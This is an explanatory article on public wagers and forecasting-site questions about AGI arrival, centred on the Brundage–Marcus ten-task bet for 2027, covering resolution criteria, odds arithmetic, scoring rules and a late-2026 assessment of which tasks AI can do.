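# Public bets and forecasting questions on whether AGI arrives by 2027–2030

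## What is a public bet or forecasting question on AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Short-timeline forecasters think it will probably arrive by about 2030, and skeptics think that unlikely. Some people on both sides have turned this disagreement into something that can be settled by a set date, either a wager or a question on a forecasting website. In the best known wager, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bet on whether AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Many more people have entered forecasts on Metaculus, a site that pools probabilities, or traded on Manifold, where users bet with play money.

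### Why the word needs a test

A bet on AGI needs an agreed definition of the term. Without one, two people who bet on "AGI by 2030" may discover at the deadline that they meant different things by it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Legg co-authored the 2026 paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind, and it still starts from the complaint that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward AGI.

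Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a system on ten abilities worth 10% each, so that 100% is AGI. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skills on tasks that are new to it, rather than by the jobs it can do or the breadth of its knowledge.

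These differences in definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that today's generative systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under psychometric and skill-learning definitions. It could not be judged under an economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution, but it seems unlikely that a second scorer would get the same verdict under every definition.

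So anyone who wants to bet has to replace the word "AGI" with a test. Forecasters call the written conditions "resolution criteria" and the person or body that applies them the resolver. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, which is to ask whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this check is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, since it's unclear how to tell one type of AI goal from another. "Will AGI arrive before 2030?" would do no better. In such cases, the guidelines advise asking a series of specific, testable questions instead, and a list of ten tasks is one way to do that.

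### Bets, pools and markets

In a bet between named people, the two bettors write the criteria and choose the resolver, which may be a judge they both trust or the bettors themselves. Each puts up a stake, and the loser pays. Because both are named, the loser also loses some credibility, which could easily be the larger loss for a well-known person with a modest stake.

Metaculus is a forecast pool whose forecasters stake nothing. Any logged-in user can propose a question, moderators select and edit the proposals, and only the site's administrators can resolve them. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and the administrators follow the written text whenever they can. Besides resolving a question as Yes or No, they can resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't properly account for them. Ambiguous and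 annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score. For questions that might rank in the top 1% for impact, Metaculus can also hand the decision to a Resolution Council, which is one or more people named in the criteria.

A Metaculus forecaster posts a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The site publishes a Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Forecasters gain or lose points depending on how good their forecasts are, and good forecasters also earn medals and, in some tournaments, a share of a cash prize.

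A prediction market turns forecasts into prices. On Manifold, traders buy shares in Yes or No. A Yes share pays one unit if the market resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, so a price of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 50%. The market's creator writes its criteria and resolves it, and Manifold lets creators use their own judgement. Moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional circumstances. Moderators or staff can also cancel a market, which Manifold calls resolving to N/A. Traders then get their stakes back, and anyone who had already sold at a profit has to return the profit.

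Manifold's currency is called mana. Every user starts with 1,000 mana for free, and nobody can convert it into cash. *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people want play money because it is effectively a reputation system, which seems right.

Other markets use real money, and traders can lose whatever they paid for their shares. The company publishes the criteria, but who decides the outcome varies by company. According to *Mantic Monday*, an early-2026 column on the same blog, a staff member decides at Kalshi, while at Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to those on the winning side, so each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote. The obvious guess is that they will vote for the true answer, which is why the system works most of the time.

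### "Before 2030?" and "when?"

"Will an AI pass this test before 2030?" is a yes/no question with a deadline. It can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but it can't resolve No until the deadline arrives. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point about a new human landing on the Moon. A skeptic who answers No could therefore lose next week but has to wait until the deadline to win, while someone who answers Yes knows in advance the date when they will be wrong if no AI has passed.

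On a date question, such as "When will an AI pass this test?", each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. If years pass without an AGI, forecasters can shift their probability to later years, so the published date might move from 2030 to 2033 and then to 2036 without anyone losing. The question can also resolve because its range ends before the event happens. Metaculus resolved a question on when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly as later than March 29, 2022, the upper bound, because the booster had not flown by then. When the range runs for decades, though, its end is far off. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of the question, so early mistakes eventually count, but forecasters see the score only when the question resolves.

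Yes/no questions are more useful for the argument about short timelines, but date questions give more information about what people believe at any one moment.

### Odds, medians and scores

Stakes in a bet need not be equal. Suppose Ana thinks some AI will pass an agreed test before 2030 and Ben doubts it. Ana puts up $200, Ben puts up $800, and the winner takes the whole $1,000. The chance of winning at which a bettor neither gains nor loses on average is the break-even probability:

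break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + other stake)

For Ana this is 200 / (200 + 800), or 20%. For Ben it is 80%, so he should take the bet only if he thinks the chance of a pass is below 20%. If Ana believes the chance is 30%, she expects to gain 0.30 × $800 − 0.70 × $200 = $100. If Ben believes it is 10%, he expects to gain 0.90 × $200 − 0.10 × $800, which is also $100. Both can sign in good faith. (The formula ignores interest, and the risk that the loser doesn't pay.)

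Assuming Ana is betting to make money, her bet shows only that she puts the chance of AGI before 2030 above 20%. She may still think it unlikely, though spectators often read more into such a bet. In a market, the price of a share gives this threshold in place of the formula. In Manifold's example, a trader who buys at $0.50 when the true chance is 60% gains an average of ten cents a share.

Date forecasts raise a different problem, which is how to summarize a spread of dates as a single date. If a forecaster considers 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2100 equally likely, the median is 2032 and the mean is 2046. Changing the last date from 2100 to 2300 raises the mean to 2086 but leaves the median at 2032. This is a good reason to report medians for AGI forecasts, which tend to have a long tail of late dates because most people leave some room for the possibility that AGI takes a very long time.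 If they also leave room for it never arriving, the mean doesn't exist.

The Metaculus community median is the year by which forecasters together give the event a 50% chance of having happened, not the year in which they predict it will happen. The forecaster with the five dates has a median of 2032 but still gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, so a median after a deadline is no evidence that the forecaster would bet heavily on No.

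Once a yes/no question has resolved, anyone can score the probabilities. The simplest common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If Ana posts her 30% on a forecasting site and no AI passes the test in time, she scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. If one does, she scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

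Ana can't improve her expected score by posting a probability she doesn't believe. With an honest 30%, her expected score is 0.70 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she posted 10% to look hard-headed, it would be 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Metaculus uses a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong.

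Metaculus also warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative. A person who gave an event a 10% chance gets a poor Brier score of 0.81 if it happens, but events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. This matters a lot for AGI questions because the arrival of AGI can't be repeated to check whether 10% was a reasonable forecast.

### The case for betting in public, and the main doubt

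Someone who bets on AGI has to say what would count as AGI, by what date, and at what odds. Without such terms, a commentator can say for a decade that AGI is close, or nowhere near, and never be clearly wrong. The criteria also stay fixed after the bet is made, which is useful because, as Hendrycks and colleagues complain, the standard for AGI keeps shifting as AI systems master new tasks. A public bet also leaves a record. Metaculus keeps pages for prominent people that list each prediction with its date and source, next to the community's forecasts on related questions.

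The main doubt about these bets is that the wording may decide who wins, regardless of who was right about the world. *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, starts with a Manifold market on how much of a given day would pass before somebody used a "big red button" to take down the forum's front page. The page went down within a couple of hours, apparently because a bug let unauthorised users press the button. The market's creator ruled that this didn't count, and later cancelled the market. According to the post, vague criteria lead traders to bet on how the resolver will rule rather than on what will happen.

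Tighter wording helps with this, but a commenter under the same post argues that more detailed criteria are more likely to differ from the question people wanted answered. The commenter cites a Kalshi market on whether student loan debt would be forgiven. Its rules were about as explicit as possible and required forgiveness by law or executive order. The debt relief came by another route, and traders who had foreseen it lost money.

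Only a small share of all markets end in disputes like this. *Mantic Monday* estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, and it attributes most of the famous disputes to honest ambiguity, because no rule-writer can specify every possible state of the world. But many of those markets concern things like sports results, which are easy to check. A better comparison for AGI is the Polymarket question of whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, on which traders bet over $100 million. He wore jackets that could arguably be called suits, and the voters changed sides several times before they settled on No. Everyone in that dispute could at least see the jackets, but the resolver of an AGI bet will have to apply phrases that two people wrote years earlier to systems that neither of them had seen.

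## What exactly did Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus bet?

Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus published their bet in Marcus's newsletter on 30 December 2024, under the title *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as its Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, and was working as an independent AI policy researcher. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University. He also built an AI company and sold it to Uber, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

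Brundage and Marcus expect very different things from AI. In 2025 Brundage forecast "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", as quoted in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly round-up of claims with dates attached. Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "deeply flawed imitators". They are closer on what they want to happen. Brundage thinks very rapid progress is the default but wants it slowed somewhat, and Marcus also worries about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values doesn't keep up.

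### The ten tasks

Marcus had already set versions of all ten tasks in public challenges to Elon Musk. The tasks about novels, code and proofs come from a 2022 letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Most of the others come from a 2024 essay, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, and the film task draws on both. He and Brundage group the tasks by the kind of person who could do them.

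Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult:

1. Watch a mainstream film it hasn't seen or read about, follow the twists, know when to laugh, answer questions about the characters and their motives, and summarize the film without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer the same kinds of questions, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obviously making things up.
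4. Pick up the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in the game's world.

Two call for a human expert:

5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or a conversation with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together doesn't count.

The last four are at the limit of what the most capable humans can do:

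7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Take proofs from the mathematical literature and translate them from ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language that a computer can check.

None of the ten tasks involves a robot. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Of the eleven everyday tasks in Marcus's 2024 essay, seven were physical, such as cleaning an unfamiliar house or making breakfast in a stranger's kitchen. Dropping them made the list easier for an AI without a body, but it also raised the share of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks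 from three in fourteen to three in ten.

### Eight by the end of 2027

Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027; otherwise, Marcus wins. A panel of judges decides, and both men must agree on its members. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so the result could easily come well into 2028.

By June 2026, Marcus and Brundage had not listed any judges on the bet's page. They may have approached people privately. In a reply to a reader under the post, Marcus apparently mentioned that he isn't a judge.

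The judges have to decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost. Brundage and Marcus suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They chose feasibility so that an AI wouldn't fail a task merely because nobody had tried it, for instance because there was no money in it. This favors Brundage, since software that can tell when to laugh at a film has no obvious market. But it also makes the panel's job harder, because when nobody has attempted a task, the judges have no system to test and would have to estimate what somebody could have built within those limits.

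The panel will probably have to rely on what companies and researchers have already shown. It is unlikely to build a system to find out, because trying eight tasks at the full budget would take $8 million in computing and 80 person-weeks of labor, and the bet is for only $22,000.

The bet also requires some generality. Ten completely separate systems don't qualify, and neither does a system built entirely for one task. Some tailoring is allowed, on the grounds that no human could write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. This condition is looser than the one in Marcus's 2022 letter challenging Musk, which required a single system, as Marcus clarified in June 2024. But the bet with Brundage requires AI to do a larger share of the listed tasks, 80% rather than the 60% (three of five) that would have won Musk the earlier challenge. Marcus and Brundage don't set a maximum number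 of systems, so if four systems did two tasks each, the judges would have to decide whether that was general enough.

### The stakes and the odds

Brundage staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the loser donates his stake to a charity of the winner's choice. Both have also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so $22,000 goes to charity in any case and the winner chooses where all of it goes.

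At these stakes, Brundage's break-even probability is:

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 0.909, or about 91%

The pledge doesn't change this. Brundage could have given $20,000 to a charity he likes without betting at all. By betting, he gives up the certainty of directing $20,000 for a chance of directing $22,000, and that is an even trade if his chance of winning is 20/22. (This assumes he sees no value in a donation to Marcus's charity.)

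Marcus needs only about a 9% chance of winning to break even. Some readers evidently took his small stake as a sign of doubt, because the two men later added a note to explain that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that nobody should infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Accepting the bet shows only that Marcus puts his chance of winning above 9%. His forecasts are better evidence of what he believes. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor later graded the prediction as correct.

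Outside forecasters have been much closer to Marcus's view than to the 91% chance of winning that Brundage needs to break even. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. By October 2025, *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* listed his chance as 14.5%. At that probability, Brundage's side of the bet was worth 0.145 × $2,000 − 0.855 × $20,000, an average loss of about $16,800. The January group was small, but the October estimate would have to be about 76 percentage points too low for Brundage to break even.

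### How hard is eight out of ten?

Even if AI will probably do each of the tasks, Brundage may still be more likely to lose the bet than win it.

Suppose AI has the same chance *p* of managing each task, and that success on one task says nothing about success on another. Brundage wins if AI fails two tasks, one task or none. There are 45 ways to choose two failures out of ten and 10 ways to choose one, so his chance is

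45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

For Brundage's chance of winning to reach 91%, *p* has to be about 89%. If *p* is 80%, which is still a confident forecast for most of these tasks, he wins only 68% of the time and loses about $5,100 on average.

But the tasks aren't independent. Companies tend to use the same underlying models for many kinds of work, so an improvement in one kind often carries over to others. For example, a method that stopped models from making things up would help with film summaries, obituaries and legal briefs. Whatever makes an AI good at novels would presumably help with screenplays too. One panel will also judge all ten tasks, so if it interprets "caliber" strictly for books, it will probably do the same for films.

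At the opposite extreme, where AI either does all ten tasks or fails all ten, Brundage's chance of winning is *p*.

| Chance of success on each task | Brundage wins if tasks are independent | Brundage wins if tasks succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 70% | 38% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 89% | 91% | 89% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% |

Below about 87% per task, Brundage is better off if the tasks succeed or fail together, because he needs nearly all of them to succeed. The true value is somewhere between the two columns. But he needs about 90% confidence per task to break even in both columns, so the correlation makes little difference to whether the bet was good for him.

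The other unrealistic assumption, that all the tasks are equally likely, matters more. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, because the other seven tasks are one too few to win. If AI does exactly one of the three, it must also do all seven others. If it does two, it can miss one of the seven, and if it does all three, it can miss two.

Even if AI were certain to do the other seven tasks, Brundage would need it to have a 55% chance on each of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks to give him a 91% chance of winning, assuming the three are independent (1 − 0.45³ ≈ 0.91). If those three succeed or fail together, he would need a 91% chance on them. If AI instead had a 95% chance on each of the seven and a 50% chance on each of the three, all independent, it would do 8.15 tasks on average. That is more than the eight Brundage needs, but he would win only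 74% of the time.

Metaculus forecasts are consistent with this. In January 2025, forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, but they gave AI a 99% chance of being able to answer questions reliably about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of being able to translate arbitrary proofs. The two extra years explain some of the gap, but much of the rest probably comes from doubts about whether AI will produce prize-winning books, films and discoveries.

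### Do the hardest tasks ask for more than AGI?

Several readers objected to the list on similar grounds as soon as it appeared. One commenter under Marcus and Brundage's post expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027, but pointed out that almost no humans can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. The commenter thought an AI that did so would be verging on superintelligence, and concluded that Marcus had got a good deal. Another reader said the AI would have to be better than 99.99999% of people.

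The history of the tasks supports this objection. Marcus wrote the 2024 essay in reply to Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. One piece of intellectual work that the best humans can do and AI can't is enough to refute a claim like that, so it made sense to include the hardest work he could think of. He described the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks as things that some of the most skilled humans manage "at least occasionally". He and Brundage then used these tasks in a bet about AGI, which is a weaker claim than Musk's.

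The tasks also go beyond Marcus's own definitions of AGI. In the 2022 letter, he defined it as flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to, or beyond, that of humans. The 2025 definition he co-authored with Dan Hendrycks and others requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. Most well-educated adults would score zero on tasks 7, 8 and 9, and it is hard to think of anyone who could do all three.

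In the list's defense, Brundage agreed to it, and the bet is supposed to test views he had already stated. If he expects AI to be superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, requiring one of three prize-level achievements doesn't seem unreasonable. The two men were also careful about what they claimed for the result. They agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that the "general" in artificial general intelligence had arrived. A test that is harder than necessary can still justify that claim, because any AI that passes it has also met the lower standard. They don't claim that falling short would be strong evidence of the opposite.

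So the objection shows that Marcus could win the bet in a world that many people would describe as having AGI, though it doesn't show that the bet is unfair. A lower threshold would have fixed most of this problem. One reader offered to take Marcus's side even if AI needed to complete only seven tasks, or six. On those terms, Brundage could win without AI producing any prize-level work, and the bet would be much closer to what people usually mean by AGI.

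### How the wording has changed

Besides the note on the odds, Marcus and Brundage have amended two of the tasks since they published the bet.

They added that biographies and obituaries should match *New York Times* obituaries in length and quality, so a competent paragraph without errors would not be enough. The standard is still subjective, because the panel has to decide how good a *Times* obituary is.

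The change to the mathematics task is more substantial. The original wording asked for "arbitrary" proofs, which in principle means that a single untranslatable proof anywhere in the literature would sink the AI. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about how the challenge was set up, and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. (Litt is generally seen as a skeptic, though according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) he now expects to lose a bet of his own against AI mathematics.)

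After that discussion, Marcus and Brundage limited the test to proofs that rely only on theorems and definitions in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that a reader can trace back to those libraries with limited extra reading. The AI passes if it succeeds on 20 out of 20 papers with such proofs from different areas of mathematics.

This makes the task much more definite and the papers easier, but 20 out of 20 is a demanding score. If a system succeeds on each paper 95% of the time, and the papers are independent, it gets a perfect score only 36% of the time. At 99% per paper, it does so 82% of the time. The Manifold market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* uses the same sentence from Marcus's 2022 letter, but its creator will accept an AI that can handle 75% of the proofs in that year's mathematics preprints. On 20 papers of that difficulty, a system with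 a 75% success rate would get a perfect score about 0.3% of the time. The bet uses easier papers, so the gap between the two standards is smaller than that figure suggests, but an AI could plausibly pass on Manifold and fail with Brundage's panel.

The bet limits extra reading to "N" pages, but Marcus and Brundage have not yet specified N, which they marked as to be announced. The judges have the final say here too.

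### The phrases a panel will have to interpret

Pulitzer juries don't apply a standard that a panel could use to decide whether a book is "Pulitzer-caliber." The novelist Rebecca Makkai, who has chaired the fiction jury, explains in *Book Prizes Don't Work How You Think* that small groups of judges, usually three or five, pick the winners according to their idiosyncratic tastes. They name three finalists for a Pulitzer, and there is always a fourth book that nearly made it. That book is presumably of Pulitzer caliber too, and perhaps so is the tenth. A generous panel could accept any novel that a serious jury might have shortlisted, while a strict one could require a book that compares well with past winners.

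A commenter under Marcus and Brundage's post proposed a blind test for books and screenplays, in which judges read unfamiliar work without knowing which texts an AI wrote. The AI passes if the judges group its text with the award-winning human ones. This would keep the judges' feelings about AI out of the decision, but it wouldn't settle how many texts the AI should submit, or whether it could pass with a strong novel but without an equally strong work of non-fiction, which the task also asks for.

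"Little or no human involvement" could cause even more trouble. Suppose someone has an AI write a thousand novels, reads them, and sends the best one to the panel. The AI wrote every word, but a human did an editor's work by choosing the book. If another AI did the choosing, the case for little human involvement would be much stronger. The condition is also in some tension with the ten person-weeks that the bettors allow for each task. The natural reading is that people may spend that time setting the system up, but not helping with the book or the discovery itself, though Marcus and Brundage don't say so.

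The problem is worse for the science task. The same commenter suggested that a specialized system such as AlphaFold might manage the Nobel task, since its builders had just won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold would probably fail because humans were heavily involved, both in picking the problem and in building a system to solve it, and because that system has a single purpose. An AI that chose its own question and found something important would be a better candidate. Even then, the panel might have only a few months to judge whether the discovery was "paradigm-shifting", and scientists often need years to see what a result has changed.

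The coding task requires "bug-free" code, which is hard to judge. Testing can find bugs, but it can't show that a 10,000-line program has none, and human programmers don't usually meet that standard either. Read literally, the requirement would be nearly impossible to meet, so a sensible panel will probably accept code that survives a thorough review. The line count is also a poor measure of difficulty. As another reader pointed out, 10,000 lines of an operating system's core are far harder to write than 10,000 lines of an ordinary website, and some programming languages fit much more logic into a line than others.

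Marcus and Brundage ask for reliability in the novel and code tasks, but they don't say how many good legal briefs or biographies an AI needs to produce. One reader worried that a single lucky brief without an invented case would be enough, which would leave the bet open to cherry-picking. The bettors could have dealt with this by fixing a sample and a pass mark in advance, as they did in the mathematics amendment, but they haven't done so for the other nine tasks.

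Instead, they give the panel broad discretion. This works well for small ambiguities. When a reader asked what an AI should say about a film whose ending viewers still argue over, Marcus appears to have replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. Any reasonable panel would accept that. Discretion also protects both men from a result that follows the wording of a task but misses its point.

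No one can know in advance how the panel will rule. Two careful panels could judge the same novel and the same 10,000 lines of code and differ by a task or two, which could decide the bet if the AI has done about eight. So the choice of judges may be the most important term of the bet, but Marcus and Brundage have said less about it than about any other. They haven't said how many judges there will be, when they will appoint them, or what happens if they can't agree. The longer they wait, the easier it gets for each of them to guess which phrases will be decisive and to prefer judges who read those phrases his way.

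## How many of the ten tasks can AI do at the end of 2026?

In late 2026, AI can probably do two of the ten tasks in the bet between Brundage and Marcus, and a panel could reasonably rule either way on six more. AI still seems some way from doing the other two, which are writing prize-level books and screenplays. Brundage needs eight by the end of 2027, so a panel meeting today would have to give him all six doubtful tasks for him to win.

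Marcus (2026) wrote on 2 September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

The verdicts in the table follow the bet's rule that a task counts if somebody could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. "Probably met" means a sensible panel would more likely than not accept the task, "arguable" means careful judges could disagree, and "not shown" means the results so far fall well short.

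| Task | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film | Arguable | Visual jokes, and plots that run for two hours |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Probably met | How few mistakes "reliably" allows |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | Arguable | Dull prose and stray errors |
| 4. Learn a new video game | Arguable | Whether skill at small games carries over to big ones |
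| 5. Write legal briefs | Arguable | Persuasiveness, and real cases cited for the wrong point |
| 6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Arguable | Bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not shown | Quality of the prose |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown | Quality of the story and dialogue |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | Arguable | Human involvement, and whether mathematics counts |
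| 10. Formalize proofs | Probably met | Translating other people's proofs |

AI has generally done best on tasks where it can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why this helps so much in software engineering (SWE). An AI can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for weeks, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. Companies can also train models more easily on work that a computer can grade. Neither advantage applies to a novel, because no program can reliably tell whether a chapter is good.

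### Formalizing proofs

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the AI gets immediate feedback when it has to try again.

By August 2026, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that scored its own January forecasts about AI. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. An AI that can settle an open question and formalize the answer seems likely to be able to formalize proofs that humans have already written.

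The bet between Marcus and Brundage sets a somewhat different task. An AI must formalize proofs from 20 existing papers in different areas of mathematics, and it has to succeed on all 20. To translate someone else's proof, it has to fill in whatever the author left out as obvious, whereas for its own proof it can choose a route that suits the libraries of formal mathematics. It's also hard to infer how often the model fails from "many" of 722 manuscripts, since OpenAI might have formalized only the easier ones.

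Retries make a score of 20 out of 20 easier to reach than it looks. The suggested computing budget of $1 million is $50,000 per paper, which should pay for many attempts. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success and attempts were independent, ten attempts per paper would give the AI a 98% chance of a perfect score. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because the AI is more likely to fail on a paper it has already failed on. But the bet limits the test to papers that rest entirely or almost entirely on existing formal libraries, which excludes many of the hardest ones.

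The panel would still need mathematicians to check that each formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement. An AI could drop a condition or define a term too narrowly and prove something easier. Checking for this would be tedious, but twenty statements are few enough for experts to compare by hand.

### Ten thousand lines of code

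AI met the coding task's length requirement some time ago. In *AI #169*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, thezvi reported that Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, was rewritten in the Rust programming language in nine days. The rewrite came to over a million lines, a hundred times what the bet requires.

However, the rewrite was a port, so the AI started with a working program that defined what the new one had to do. It also had expert supervision from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and described the port in July 2026. The bet requires the AI to write code from a plain-language description, or from a conversation with someone who isn't an expert. A non-expert will leave out most of the details and may not notice when the AI guesses them wrong.

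In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organization METR, models work for weeks with little supervision to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that the best model scored 56%. That is impressive, but "reliably" and "bug-free" presumably require a much higher score, and the models had existing programs to imitate.

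Redwood Research describes two even larger projects, each of which might take 3 to 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance, and with some nudges to keep going, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One result came close to or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

The verdict on this task depends heavily on whether the panel requires AI to succeed half the time or nine times in ten. The same post estimated that AI in March 2026 could succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas and take a person somewhere between a month and several years. At 90% reliability, it forecast that AI at the end of 2026 could handle only far shorter tasks, more like hours or days. Ten thousand lines of careful code probably take one programmer months, so AI would pass at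 50% reliability and fail at 90%.

Those tests used models from early 2026, and later models are better. A panel might already pass the best systems if it accepts ordinary professional quality in place of "bug-free", but a panel that interprets "reliably" strictly would probably not pass them yet.

### New video games

The best-known results come from Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Planned Obsolescence considers not very far from the time a typical ten-year-old would need. Fable probably meets the bet's speed requirement, because the bet only requires the AI to learn the basics in minutes or hours, and Fable's 50 hours covered the whole game.

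But *Pokémon* isn't new. *FireRed* is a remake of *Red*, and the internet has been full of guides to both for decades, so an AI that has read them hasn't had to work the game out. In *Slay the Spire*, a card game with a lot of chance, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. The agents used software built specially for the game, so the result is weaker evidence for the bet.

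ARC-AGI-3 deals with both problems. It is a benchmark of small original games that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra on the same day at 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model as it plays.

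The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same harness, but 99.9% seems more relevant to the bet. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring, and a harness that helps with every game in the set is much less tailored than software written for one game.

The larger doubt is how far success on small puzzle games carries over to "almost any new video game", which also includes fast action games and long strategy games. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests something closer to a long strategy game, the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Models play it repeatedly and have the chance to learn from their mistakes, but as of July, Epoch saw little evidence that they did.

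EBR-bench is a demanding test for this task, since a person can learn the basics of a game and then stop improving. It also predates Astra by two months. But the bet's wording also includes "master", and a player who is no better at a game on the tenth attempt than on the first has mastered little of it.

At least one skeptic expects AI to be able to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* makes this forecast even though it also predicts that people will conclude that language models are plateauing.

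### Novels and films

At the end of 2025, reading comprehension was the only one of the ten tasks that Taylor thought AI could "perhaps" pass. The case that AI can pass it is stronger a year later, if only because the models are better. A current model can read a long novel all at once, so it doesn't have to work from a summary or fragments.

The remaining disagreement is over the word "reliably". Marcus still says that machines make things up and people mostly don't. A model that answers 48 of 50 questions well and invents a scene for the other two would get an excellent grade in a literature class, but it might fail a strict reading of the bet. It seems fairer to compare the AI with people who have just finished the same book, because they also forget names and misread motives, and this is one of the four tasks that the bettors say an ordinary adult could do.

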